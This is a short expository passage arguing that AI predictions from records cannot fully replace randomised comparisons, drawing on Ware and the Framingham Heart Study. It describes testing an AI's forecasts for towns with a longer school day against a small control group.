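Ware made a related argument against replacing randomised trials with records. Known predictors usually explain only a small part of the differences between patients. The Framingham Heart Study identified several important risk factors for heart attacks, yet people in its high-risk group had only about a 10 percent chance of having one within two years. Today's AI may predict much better than the methods of 1989, and a town's average is easier to predict than one patient's outcome. But comparisons based on records would still be biased if towns chose their policies for reasons missing from those records.

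An authority can test the AI by having it publish forecasts for the longer-day towns before their results arrive. If the forecasts are accurate for several years, the authority has a good reason to keep fewer towns on that policy. With 20 of the 200 communities on the longer day, the group's average has a standard error of 2.2 points, so one year's results would reliably reveal only errors of well over four points. The authority would also have to repeat the test as conditions changed, which it can do only while some towns still have a longer day.
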